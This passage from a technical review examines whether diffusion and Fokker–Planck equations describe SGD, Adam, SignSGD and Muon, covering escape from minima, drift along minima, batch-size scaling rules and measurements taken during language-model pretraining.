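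They tested the formula on a standard function with many minima and on small fully connected networks, repeating each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape rate was linear in the batch size and in the inverse learning rate $1/\eta$, as predicted. To vary the sharpness, they replaced the loss $L(\theta)$ with $L(\sqrt k\,\theta)$, which multiplies every curvature by $k$. In rescaled coordinates, SGD on the new loss with learning rate $\eta$ takes the same steps as SGD on the old loss with learning rate $k\eta$. The sharpness experiment therefore repeats the learning-rate experiment, and it would give the same result even if the gradient noise were unrelated to the curvature.

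For their test on a network, Mori and colleagues trained one with ten hidden units to tell even digits from odd ones until its loss settled at about 0.035. They then measured how long SGD took to exceed various loss thresholds, rather than to cross a barrier. The times followed a power law with roughly the predicted exponents, for $h_a=95.6$ and $n=9$. They had estimated $n$ at about 10 from the Hessian and chose 9 because it fitted. The formula also predicts that a minimum becomes unstable when $n$ exceeds $2(B/\eta h_a+1)$. Since ordinary stability requires $\eta h_a<2$, this instability can occur first only if $n$ is above $B+2$, so it matters only for very small batches.

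### Rare events that the diffusion gets wrong

All of these formulas describe the diffusion, but weak approximation doesn't guarantee that SGD escapes at the same rate, because escape is a rare event whose waiting time grows exponentially in $1/\eta$.

A straight slope shows how large the error can be. Suppose the loss rises with slope $g$, and in each step the noise pushes the parameter uphill by $\eta\xi$, where $\xi$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The master equation has a stationary solution of the form $e^{-r\theta/\eta}$ on this slope. Since a step moves a run by $\eta(\xi-g)$, the rate $r$ must satisfy

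$$\mathbb E\big[e^{r(\xi-g)}\big]=1.$$

The Fokker–Planck equation gives $r=2g$, which is correct only if $\xi$ is Gaussian. The time to climb a distance $d$ grows like $e^{rd/\eta}$. With $g=0.5$, $d=1$ and $\eta=0.05$, three kinds of noise with the same mean and variance give:

| Noise in one step | $r$ | $e^{rd/\eta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as in the diffusion | 1.00 | $5\times10^8$ |
| $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability | 1.22 | $4\times10^{10}$ |
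| $+3$ with probability 0.1, otherwise $-\tfrac13$ | 0.61 | $2\times10^5$ |

The diffusion escapes 80 times too fast in the second row and 2,500 times too slowly in the third. Halving the learning rate squares both factors, so the predicted escape times get worse as the learning rate shrinks.

Larger batches do not help either. The average in the equation for $r$ is then a product of $B$ equal factors, one per example, so $r$ is exactly $B$ times its value for single examples, and the diffusion's $r$ grows by the same factor. The batch noise gets closer to a Gaussian, but climbing the slope requires a more extreme and less Gaussian part of its distribution. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) says that the white-noise assumption in earlier large-deviation studies of SGD leads to longer escape times. This happens in the third row, but when the noise has a small maximum, as in the second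 row, the assumption leads to shorter escape times.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, worked out the probabilities of rare paths for the discrete process itself. They assign each path a cost, computed from the full distribution of the gradient noise, so that a run follows the path with probability of about $e^{-\text{cost}/\eta}$. Moving downhill with the gradient flow costs nothing. The *energy* $E_i$ of a minimum is the smallest total cost of a set of transitions that leads to it from every other minimum, saddle and maximum. In the long run, SGD is near minimum $i$ with probability proportional to

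$$e^{-E_i/\eta},$$

up to errors in the exponent that are small compared with $1/\eta$. Runs are exponentially unlikely to be near a saddle or far from all critical points.

For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $E_i$ is $2L_i/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $L_i$ is the loss at the minimum. This agrees with the Gibbs density, so the lowest minimum is favoured. For other noise, the favoured minimum need not be the lowest. For example, suppose the noise is that in the last row of the table, with rare large pushes to the right, and two valleys lie side by side with walls that include a stretch of slope 0.5. Runs can climb out of the left valley but not the right one, because no leftward push is larger than $\tfrac13$. All runs end up in the right valley, even if the left one is deeper, whereas the diffusion would put nearly all of them in the deeper valley.

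If several minima tie for the lowest energy, the exponent is the same for all of them. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) uses a classical result to calculate each one's share of the probability. The share depends on the curvature of the energy function at that minimum, not of the loss, and minima where the energy function is flatter get more.

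Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, used the same costs to estimate how long SGD takes to reach the global minimum. The mean time grows like $e^{E/\eta}$, where $E$ depends on the worst trap a run may fall into, even if that trap is not on the direct route. They tested this on a function of two variables with three minima, starting SGD near the middle one 500 times at each learning rate. Some runs crossed directly to the global minimum, while others first fell into the minimum on the far side. The deeper trap there determined how fast the mean time grew as the learning rate fell. A line with the predicted slope fitted the logarithm of the mean time against $1/\eta$ with an $R^2$ of 0.97. They used Gaussian noise, for which the diffusion gives the same exponent, so the experiment doesn't test the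 part of the theory that goes beyond the diffusion.

Both papers assume that the gradient noise acts in every direction at every point, so neither covers a network with more parameters than training examples. Barbieri and colleagues need a similar condition to show that the diffusion's mean exit time is finite, and note that it is infinite without noise. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs losses on which discrete SGD escapes arbitrarily slowly even with noise, whatever the learning rate.

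### Slow motion along connected minima

A run can also move from one minimum to another without crossing a barrier. If a network has $D$ parameters and one output, and fits $N$ examples exactly, its minima typically form a smooth surface with $D-N$ dimensions. The loss is constant on this surface, but the noise makes the run drift along it in a particular direction.

The network $\hat y=w_1w_2x$ with a single example $x=1$, $y=1$ shows how. Its minima lie on the curve $w_1w_2=1$, where the only nonzero curvature is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Suppose we add *label noise*, a random error of $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ in the label at every step. On the curve, the error times the input is $\pm\delta$, and by the earlier calculation each step multiplies $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by about $1-\eta^2\delta^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.5$, a run that starts near $(2,\,0.5)$ reaches the curve within about a hundred steps,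 but takes about 28,000 more to halve the difference between the squared weights. The curvature falls from 4.25 toward its lowest value of 2, at $w_1=w_2=1$.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that a point that fits the data exactly attracts SGD with label noise only if no nearby point that also fits the data exactly has a smaller average squared gradient of the network's output. For squared error, this quantity is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all curvatures.

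The mechanism follows from the earlier equation, in which the mean of a cloud of runs descends $L+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(CH)$, where $C$ is the cloud's covariance. Label noise has covariance $\Sigma=\delta^2H$ on the surface of minima, so the cloud settles to a variance of $\eta\delta^2/2$ in every curved direction. The loss is constant along the surface, so only the second term moves the mean. Each step shifts it by $-\tfrac{\eta^2\delta^2}{4}\nabla\operatorname{Tr}H$, with the gradient taken along the surface. Because the shift is proportional to $\eta^2$, a run needs about $1/\eta^2$ steps to travel a fixed distance.

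Blanc and colleagues could follow the motion for only $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, over which it vanishes as $\eta$ shrinks. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved that after $\tau/\eta^2$ steps, the distribution of SGD's parameters approaches that of a slow SDE on the surface of minima. With label noise, the slow equation has no random term:

$$\frac{dY}{d\tau}=-\frac{\delta^2}{4}\,\nabla_{\!\Gamma}\operatorname{Tr}H(Y).$$

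Here $\nabla_{\!\Gamma}$ is the gradient along the surface. With other noise, its component along the surface produces Brownian motion, and the drift changes direction. For example, if the noise is equal in all directions, the drift lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures instead of their sum.

The slow equation depends on the noise only through its covariance, whereas escape times can also change by many orders of magnitude with the shape of the noise distribution. The diffusion therefore describes motion along a surface of minima much better than jumps between separate minima. Li, Wang and Arora also prove the result directly for SGD, so it doesn't rely on the diffusion staying close to SGD for that long.

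The theorem does require the following:

- The loss must have three continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks.
- The minima must form a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions everywhere, and gradient flow from nearby points must lead to it.
- The slow path must stay near that surface.
- The learning rate must be small enough that no curvature comes near the stability limit.
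- Noise must remain on the surface. If the network fits every example exactly and the labels carry no added noise, the noise covariance there is zero and the slow equation stands still.

Experiments by Blanc and colleagues show how much the last requirement matters. They tried to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, with and without label noise. The training error quickly went to zero in both cases. The test error stayed large without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

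### Freezing during training

Escape times and slow drift both describe runs already at the bottom of a valley. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, first released in January 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a run's final valley is selected before the run reaches the bottom.

Researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits with SGD and saved its parameters at many points. From each saved point they continued training on the full dataset, which removes the gradient noise, to find out which valley the run was in then. They compared the final networks by how much their misclassified test images overlapped. Continuations from early points ended in different solutions, and continuations from later points ended in flatter solutions with lower test loss. After a certain time, which they call the freezing time,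 all continuations led to much the same solution.

They repeated this for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting. Runs with a larger $\eta/B$ froze later in training time $\eta k$ and ended in flatter, more widely spread places. The different endpoints show that noise changed where the runs were heading, but not that any run climbed over a barrier as in Kramers' calculation. Flatness is also an imperfect measure, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature of the loss without changing the network's output.

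To explain the pattern, Yang and colleagues solve a Fokker–Planck equation for a loss with two valleys of equal depth, one flatter than the other. The noise is proportional to the curvature, so runs leave the sharper valley more easily. At any fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. If the flat valley has half the curvature of the sharp one, and the barrier is three times the sharp valley's temperature, their formula predicts that 97 percent of runs will be in the flat valley, or 86 percent if the noise doubles.

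Their experiments show the opposite trend because the valleys change during training. Both get flatter and the barrier between them rises, so crossings become rarer and finally stop. With stronger noise, runs keep crossing until later in training, when the preference for the flat valley is greater. This effect outweighs the first, but in the same example, quadrupling the noise only halves the odds of ending in the sharp valley.

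Their equation keeps the diffusion coefficient outside one of the two derivatives, but it should be inside both for SGD's updates. Correcting this would favour the flat valley somewhat more, so the conclusion still holds. If that conclusion also holds for larger networks, the stationary density can't predict where a run ends, because the run stops crossing between valleys before the density becomes stationary. Predicting the endpoint would require solving the equation over the whole course of training, on a loss surface that nobody knows in advance.

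### Does the noise make networks generalize?

Researchers are interested in these questions mostly because they believe SGD's noise steers networks to minima that do well on new data. In 2016, Keskar et al. reported that large batches lead to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. In 2020, You et al. found that full-batch gradient descent could not match SGD however it was tuned.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained the residual network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step. It reached 95.68 percent validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. This run still changed the images at random, but accuracy stayed above 95 percent when they removed those changes, which left no randomness in the gradients. They needed more steps than usual, strict limits on the size of the gradient, and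 an explicit penalty.

The penalty matters for how we read the result. It comes from the modified loss, which for SGD becomes

$$L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batches}}|g_B|^2 .$$

The second term includes the total noise variance, so the penalty pushes the parameters toward places where gradient noise would be weak. Geiping and colleagues showed that training doesn't need randomness, but they replaced it with a term that imitates one of its average effects.

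The best evidence that noise helps comes from simple models. Li, Wang and Arora studied a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares and only $\kappa$ of the $d$ true coefficients are nonzero. From almost any starting point, SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate recovers the coefficients from about $\kappa\ln d$ examples. Gradient descent needs about $d$ examples when it starts from large weights. With $\kappa=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, these are roughly 90 and 10,000 examples, up to constant factors. Gradient descent can also find sparse solutions if it starts from small weights, so the advantage of noise depends on the starting point.

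Flatness alone doesn't explain such gains. In the network $\hat y=w_1w_2x$, the slow drift from $(2,\,0.5)$ to $(1,1)$ halves the curvature, but the network computes the same function throughout. Moving to a flatter minimum helps only if the network computes a better function there. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, noise clearly changed the flatness, but test accuracy varied only weakly.

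## What equation describes Adam and Muon?

Most developers train large language models with Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced, or Muon, a 2024 method by Keller Jordan and colleagues, rather than plain SGD. Both keep running averages of past gradients, so the probabilities of the next parameters depend on those averages as well as on the current parameters. An equation for these optimizers therefore has to describe the averages too.

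For each parameter, Adam keeps an average $m$ of the gradient and an average $v$ of its square:

$$m \to \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \to \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \to \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

With the common choices $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $m$ averages over roughly the last 10 steps and $v$ over the last 1,000. The small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and Adam also corrects $m$ and $v$ for starting at zero. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ gives a parameter with tiny gradients about as large a step as one with huge gradients. *RMSprop* is Adam without $m$. SignSGD is RMSprop with $\beta_2=0$, because $g/\sqrt{g^2}$ is the sign of $g$.

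Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradient matrix over steps into a matrix $M$ and then *orthogonalizes* $M$. Any matrix stretches space by certain factors, its singular values, along perpendicular directions. Orthogonalizing sets all these factors to 1, so Muon moves the weights equally far along the strong and weak directions of $M$. For a matrix with a single entry, this is the same as taking the sign.

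### Adam when noise dominates

Suppose a parameter's batch gradient $g$ has constant mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s$. Under RMSprop, $v$ settles near $\bar g^2+s^2$. If $s$ is much larger than $\bar g$, each step subtracts about $\eta g/s$, so after $k$ steps the parameter's total change has mean $-k\eta\bar g/s$ and variance $k\eta^2$. Under SGD the variance would be $k\eta^2s^2$. Because RMSprop divides the gradient by about $s$, each step adds the same variance at any batch size.

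A diffusion for RMSprop or Adam therefore has to count each step as a time $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta$. The average movement per unit of time is then $\bar g/(\eta s)$, which stays finite as $\eta\to0$ only if $s$ grows like $1/\eta$. This happens if the batch size shrinks like $\eta^2$. The averages must also cover more and more steps, or the noise in the updates averages out. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* therefore keeps three quantities fixed as $\eta$ shrinks:

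$$a = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt B}, \qquad c_1 = \frac{1-\beta_1}{\eta^2}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{1-\beta_2}{\eta^2}.$$

Because $v$ grows with the noise, the SDE follows $u=Bv$ instead. Without $\epsilon$ and the start-up corrections, and with $\Sigma_1$ as the noise covariance of a single example, it is

$$d\theta = -\frac{m}{a\sqrt u}\,dt, \qquad dm = c_1(\nabla L-m)\,dt + a\,c_1\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,dW, \qquad du = c_2\big(\operatorname{diag}\Sigma_1-u\big)\,dt.$$

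The first equation is Adam's step, since $\eta m/\sqrt v=\eta^2m/(a\sqrt u)$. In the second, one step adds noise to $m$ with covariance $(c_1\eta^2)^2\Sigma_1/B = a^2c_1^2\Sigma_1\cdot\eta^2$, which is what the random term adds in a time $\eta^2$. In the third, $Bg^2$ has mean $\operatorname{diag}\Sigma_1+B(\nabla L)^2$, and the second term vanishes as $\eta\to0$ because $B$ shrinks like $\eta^2$. The fluctuations of $g^2$ also average out over the $1/\eta^2$ steps in a unit of time. In this limit, Adam's denominators therefore measure only the gradient noise, not $\nabla L$.

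The SDE is a weak approximation with an error of at most $C\eta^2$ over a fixed time. The noise needn't be Gaussian, but it can't be very skewed or heavy-tailed. For Adam, this bound holds only after an initial stretch of training, because the start-up corrections change abruptly in the first steps. No SDE exists in the opposite case, when the gradient is much larger than the noise. The limit is an idealization, because a real batch can't have fewer than one example.

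### A density over three numbers per parameter

The matching Fokker–Planck equation describes a density $p(\theta,m,u,t)$:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla_\theta\!\cdot\!\Big(\frac{m}{a\sqrt u}\,p\Big) - c_1\nabla_m\!\cdot\!\big((\nabla L-m)\,p\big) - c_2\nabla_u\!\cdot\!\big((\operatorname{diag}\Sigma_1-u)\,p\big) + \frac{a^2c_1^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2(\Sigma_{1,ij}\,p)}{\partial m_i\,\partial m_j}.$$

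For a network with 137,000 parameters, this density is over 411,000 dimensions. The diffusion acts only on $m$, and the parameters spread because $m$ moves them, much as random knocks change a grain's velocity, which then changes its position. Integrating over $m$ and $u$ gives the density of the parameters alone, which has no closed equation because runs at the same $\theta$ can have different $m$ and $u$ and so move differently. For RMSprop the density is over $\theta$ and $u$, and for SignSGD over $\theta$ only.

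### The square-root scaling rule

Two Adam runs with the same $a$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ have the same SDE. If the batch size grows by a factor $\kappa$, keeping these quantities fixed requires multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt\kappa$ and both $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $\kappa$. The scaling rule also divides $\epsilon$ by $\sqrt\kappa$. Each step covers $\kappa$ times as much SDE time, so both runs last the same number of epochs. For a batch four times as large, the learning rate doubles, $\beta_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ falls from 0.999 to 0.996. Starting from $\beta_1=0.9$, the rule fails for $\kappa>10$ because it would make $\beta_1$ negative.

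In the same paper's experiments, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 changed the test accuracy of two CIFAR-10 image classifiers by at most 3 percent. In larger tests on ImageNet photographs and on text, accuracy differed by at most 1.5 percent and *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, by at most 0.5.

To test the SDE directly, the paper adapts SVAG by multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by $l$, dividing the learning rate by $l$, and dividing $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $l^2$. Each Adam step becomes $l^2$ smaller steps with two batches each, or 128 batch gradients at $l=8$. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, runs with $l$ up to 8 stayed close to ordinary Adam in accuracy, gradient length and total noise variance. The last two are smooth test functions, so this test checks more than the accuracy comparisons for SGD.

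### Sign descent

Compagnoni and colleagues wanted equations that don't require the noise to dominate, and started with SignSGD. If a coordinate has gradient $\nabla L$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, the average sign is $\operatorname{erf}\!\big(\nabla L/(s\sqrt2)\big)$. Each step has length $\eta$, so the variance of the sign is 1 minus the square of that average. One step again takes time $\eta$, and the SDE is

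$$d\theta = -\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\nabla L}{s\sqrt2}\Big)dt + \sqrt{\eta}\,\sqrt{1-\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\nabla L}{s\sqrt2}\Big)^2}\;dW.$$

When the gradient is far larger than the noise, the parameter moves at full speed with almost no randomness. When the gradient is a tenth of the noise, the average sign is 0.08, and a step goes the right way 54 percent of the time. For gradients this small relative to the noise, the drift is about $0.80\,\nabla L/s$, so noise slows the descent, whereas in SGD noise affects only the spread.

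The factor 0.80 is twice the height at zero of a Gaussian density with unit variance. The factor changes little for other noise distributions. It is 0.71 for Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. SignSGD therefore works with noise that would make SGD's variance infinite.

Near a minimum with curvature $h$, where the noise along that direction has standard deviation $s$, the equations give these long-run variances for weight decay $\lambda$:

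| Optimizer | Variance of the parameter |
|---|---|
| SGD | $\eta s^2/2h$ |
| SignSGD | about $0.63\,\eta s/h$ |
| Adam | $\eta s/2h$ |
| AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) | $\eta/\big(2(h/s+\lambda)\big)$ |

If the noise variance is $h/B$, as the Fisher identity implies, SGD spreads the parameters equally in every curved direction, while Adam spreads them more in flatter ones. With AdamW, the parameters' variance can't exceed $\eta/2\lambda$, however strong the noise is. Simulations on quadratics with two parameters agreed with these predictions, but their minimum was at the origin, which is also where weight decay pulls the parameters. If the minimum were elsewhere, very strong noise would leave AdamW near the origin instead of near the minimum.

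The SDE for SignSGD has a finite-step error, like the one for SGD. Every SignSGD step has length exactly $\eta$, so the true variance for weak signals is $\eta s/(1.6h)$. The SDE's variance is slightly smaller, by a fraction of about $0.4\,\eta h/s$.

### Does keeping the equation keep the run?

In Compagnoni and colleagues' AdamW equation, one step takes time $\eta$, and $v$ tracks $(\nabla L)^2+\operatorname{diag}\Sigma$ instead of the noise alone. The earlier SDE requires the noise to exceed the gradient. Compagnoni and colleagues argue that it is accurate mainly near minima, where gradients are small, but the noise can also exceed the gradient far from a minimum. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the squared length of the gradient was at most a few hundred times the noise variance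 of one parameter. In a network with a million parameters, the squared gradient per parameter then averages less than a thousandth of that variance.

Compagnoni and colleagues simulated both equations and found that theirs matched Adam and RMSprop much more closely. However, they added weak Gaussian noise to full-data gradients, with a standard deviation of only $10^{-5}$ for Adam on a residual network. The gradients there were probably larger than the noise, so the earlier equation wasn't expected to apply. They also simulated the equations in time steps as long as one optimizer step, which hides most finite-step errors.

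They also object to the square-root rule because changing the batch size changes the SDE's starting value of $u=Bv$ unless $v$ changes too. This is correct but matters little, because Adam starts with $v=0$, and any other starting value fades after about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps. Their other objection is that a run with a larger learning rate moves faster, so two runs can't follow the same path just because their equation is the same. The run does move faster per step, but the rule compares runs by the number of examples processed, and on that basis the two equations they write for SGD are the same equation with time rescaled.

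They aim to preserve the final loss and the relative speeds of $m$, $v$ and $\theta$, rather than the whole run. This again multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt\kappa$, but it multiplies $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by only $\sqrt\kappa$. It also multiplies weight decay by $\sqrt\kappa$. The factor for $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ is doubtful because, when noise dominates, the denominator $\sqrt v$ also shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, so the parameters move $\kappa$ times faster per step. Matching that speed gives the earlier factor $\kappa$.

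In nine comparisons on a language model with 160 million parameters, their rule nevertheless gave the lowest perplexity every time. The large-batch runs took the same number of steps as the small-batch runs, so they saw four times as much text. The comparisons therefore show which settings train better, but they don't establish which rule best keeps training the same when the batch size changes.

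### More than one limit

Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD*, show that the two sides take different limits. In the paper's scaling, $1-\beta_2$ shrinks like $\eta^{1+c}$, the batch size shrinks like $\eta^{2c}$, and one step counts as a time $\eta^{1+c}$. Both the memory and the randomness matter in the limit only if $c$ lies between 0 and 1.

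At $c=1$ the result is the noise-dominated SDE. At $c=0$ the batch size stays fixed, and to first order the equation has no Brownian motion:

$$d\theta = -\frac{\nabla L}{\sqrt u+\epsilon}\,dt, \qquad du = \lambda_0\big((\nabla L)^2+\operatorname{diag}\Sigma-u\big)\,dt,$$

where $u=v$ and $\lambda_0=(1-\beta_2)/\eta$. Noise still slows the parameters by enlarging the denominators. Compagnoni and colleagues use this scaling for $v$ but keep a random term of size $\sqrt\eta$. In between, the random term and the squared gradient both vanish.

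A real run has one learning rate and one batch size, so it doesn't belong to any particular limit. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the constant $(1-\beta_2)/\eta$ is 1, while $(1-\beta_2)/\eta^2$ is 1,000. These values fit $c=0$ more naturally, but the noise measurements support $c=1$.

Callisti and colleagues also derive more accurate equations, with error of order $\eta^2$ at $c=0$ and $\eta^4$ at $c=1$. In these equations, a second Brownian motion drives $u$. It is independent of the one that drives the parameters, although both represent noise from the same batches. If the noise $\xi$ is symmetric, $\xi$ and $\xi^2$ are uncorrelated, and sums of many such terms behave like two independent Gaussians. The Fokker–Planck equation then also has diffusion in $u$. This extra noise can make $u$ negative, although $v$ is never negative, so Callisti and colleagues replace $\sqrt u$ with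 a smooth function that stays positive. Their numerical checks use RMSprop with six parameters.

### Where the square root stops working

The erf formula explains why one rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size can't suit every direction. If the batch grows 16-fold, the ratio of gradient to noise grows fourfold. In a direction where the ratio was 0.1, the average sign rises from 0.08 to 0.31, so multiplying the learning rate by 4 keeps the movement per example almost unchanged. In a direction where the ratio was 2, the average sign was already 0.95 and can hardly rise, so multiplying by 4 cuts the movement per example to about a quarter, and the linear rule, which multiplies by 16, is needed instead. On a quadratic with one parameter, *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* finds the same shift from square-root to linear scaling when it tunes the learning rate separately at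 each batch size.

Even where noise dominates, the step size limits how far the square-root rule works. In one step, SignSGD covers about $0.8\,\eta h/s$ of the distance to the minimum, and the rule multiplies that fraction by $\kappa$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, analyzed a regression problem with infinitely many features and noise proportional to the curvature. For one fairly easy version of the task with a million examples, the square-root rule preserves the final loss up to batches of roughly 4,000, compared with 16 for SGD with its linear rule. Both figures are accurate only up to constant factors.

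### Muon in units of examples

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, released in October 2026, derives a diffusion for Muon with time $\tau=kB$, the number of examples or tokens processed after $k$ steps. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of $M$ that each step keeps. Muon orthogonalizes a mixture of $M$ and the current gradient, with weights $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. For a weight matrix $\Theta$ the equations are

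$$dM = \rho(\nabla L-M)\,d\tau + \rho\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}dW,$$

$$d\Theta = -\frac{\eta}{B}\big(\operatorname{Orth}(Q)+\lambda\Theta\big)d\tau - \frac{\eta}{B}(1-\omega)\,D\operatorname{Orth}(Q)\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}dW,$$

with $Q=\omega M+(1-\omega)\nabla L$ and $\rho=-\ln\mu/B$. The derivative $D\operatorname{Orth}$ converts noise in the current gradient into noise in the step, and the same Brownian motion drives both equations. The Fokker–Planck equation is over $\Theta$ and $M$ together, which is two million dimensions for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. In practice AdamW trains the embeddings and some other parameters, so the full density also covers its averages.

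The batch size appears only in $\eta/B$ and $\rho$. Multiplying the batch size by $\kappa$ therefore leaves the equation unchanged if $\eta$ becomes $\kappa\eta$, $\mu$ becomes $\mu^\kappa$, and weight decay stays the same. The learning rate scales linearly because Muon normalizes $M$ itself. With the adjusted $\mu$, $M$ averages over the same number of examples at every batch size, so its noise level stays the same. Adam instead divides by the typical size of a single batch gradient, which shrinks as the batch grows.

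Exact orthogonalization isn't smooth. If a singular value shrinks to zero and the gradient then grows in the opposite direction, the orthogonalized matrix jumps, just as the sign of a number does when the number crosses zero. The proof that Muon stays close to the diffusion assumes Gaussian noise and a map with two bounded derivatives. The paper justifies the smooth map by noting that Muon in practice uses a polynomial that pushes the singular values toward 1. But the polynomial has to be steep near zero to lift small singular values, so its derivatives can be large. The error bound contains a factor $e^{1+L+L^2}$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the equation is to small displacements over the whole run. At $L=5$ the factor is about $3\times10^{13}$, so the bound gives little information about accuracy in practice.

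The paper compares this rule with one derived by minimizing a bound on Muon's convergence. The second rule multiplies $\eta$ by $\sqrt\kappa$ and leaves $\mu$ unchanged.

| Setting | Rule from the diffusion | Rule from the convergence bound | Best of all rules tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, batches from 128,000 to 2 million tokens | worse than changing nothing from 1 million tokens on | worse than changing nothing from 1 million tokens on | fixed learning rates, weight decay proportional to batch size |
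| Image classifier, batches from 256 images up | not the best | within 0.006 of the loss after full retuning | learning rates proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$, fixed weight decay |

The search covered 216 rules for the language model and 648 for the classifier. In both settings the best rule kept $\mu$ fixed, whereas the diffusion's rule changes it. Because the implementation sets $\omega=\mu$, changing $\mu$ also changes $\omega$, so that rule doesn't exactly preserve the diffusion's equation. The rule's failure at large batches therefore doesn't show whether the diffusion describes Muon at the smaller batch size where tuning began.

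## Do the assumptions hold when large language models are trained?

A failed scaling rule doesn't show which assumption behind the diffusion was wrong. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured several of the assumptions separately during *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Most of the models had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and they were usually trained with Adam or Muon.

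### Curvature under Adam and Muon

If Adam's average $v$ changes slowly, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate fixed learning rate for each weight. Stability then depends on the *preconditioned sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after dividing each weight's row by its $\sqrt v$. Because Adam's $m$ gives each new gradient a weight of only $1-\beta_1$, the limit is

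$$\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

or $38/\eta$ for $\beta_1=0.9$.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) tracked the preconditioned sharpness under AdamW over a full learning-rate schedule. The sharpness fell during *warm-up*, the initial period when the learning rate rises from a small value. It then stayed at the stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate decayed. Lowering the learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee small steps in the steepest direction, because the curvature rises along with the stability limit.

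This breaks the small-steps assumption. By the exact variance formula for momentum, with $v$ held fixed, the diffusion's error depends only on how close a direction is to its limit. The diffusion predicts half the true variance at half the limit, and a tenth at 90 percent of the limit.

Warm-up matters because early training passes through sharp regions. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that language models move from these regions toward flatter ones in the first phase of training. With a large learning rate and too little warm-up, the loss fell smoothly at first, but then training often became unstable and the loss plateaued.

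Only a few directions may be near the limit, but they have a large effect on the loss. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through a Muon run on 1.7 billion tokens of web text, and scaled the learning rate by the square root of the increase. The loss became higher than in a run that kept the small batches. Keeping small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35 to 59.5 percent of that gap over the next 8 percent of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3 percent.

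Muon seems to have a different sharpness limit. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found that Muon trained stably on CIFAR-10 images with a sharpness above the threshold that bounds Adam and RMSprop. They leave Muon's exact limit open.

This can happen with a single weight. On the loss $\tfrac12h\theta^2$, Muon without momentum moves the weight by exactly $\eta$ toward the minimum at every step, so a run that starts at $0.2\eta$ alternates between $0.2\eta$ and $-0.8\eta$ forever. Dividing the curvature by the size of the gradient, as for an adaptive optimizer, gives $5/\eta$ at the first point and $1.25/\eta$ at the second. The run exceeds the usual limit of $2/\eta$ at every other step, but it can't diverge because its steps never grow. The diffusion still describes this weight poorly, since each step is as long as the whole range in which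 the weight moves.

### How heavy the tails are

In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-style model with about 124 million parameters on the web-text dataset C4, using batches of 512 sequences of 512 tokens. Histograms of the gradient noise in individual weights at the start of training had heavier tails than a Gaussian. They also estimated the tail index with the estimator of Şimşekli and colleagues, which can return values far below 2, the Gaussian value, when the noise is Gaussian but correlated. The histograms are better evidence of heavy tails because they don't pool different weights, but a histogram can't show that the variance is infinite.

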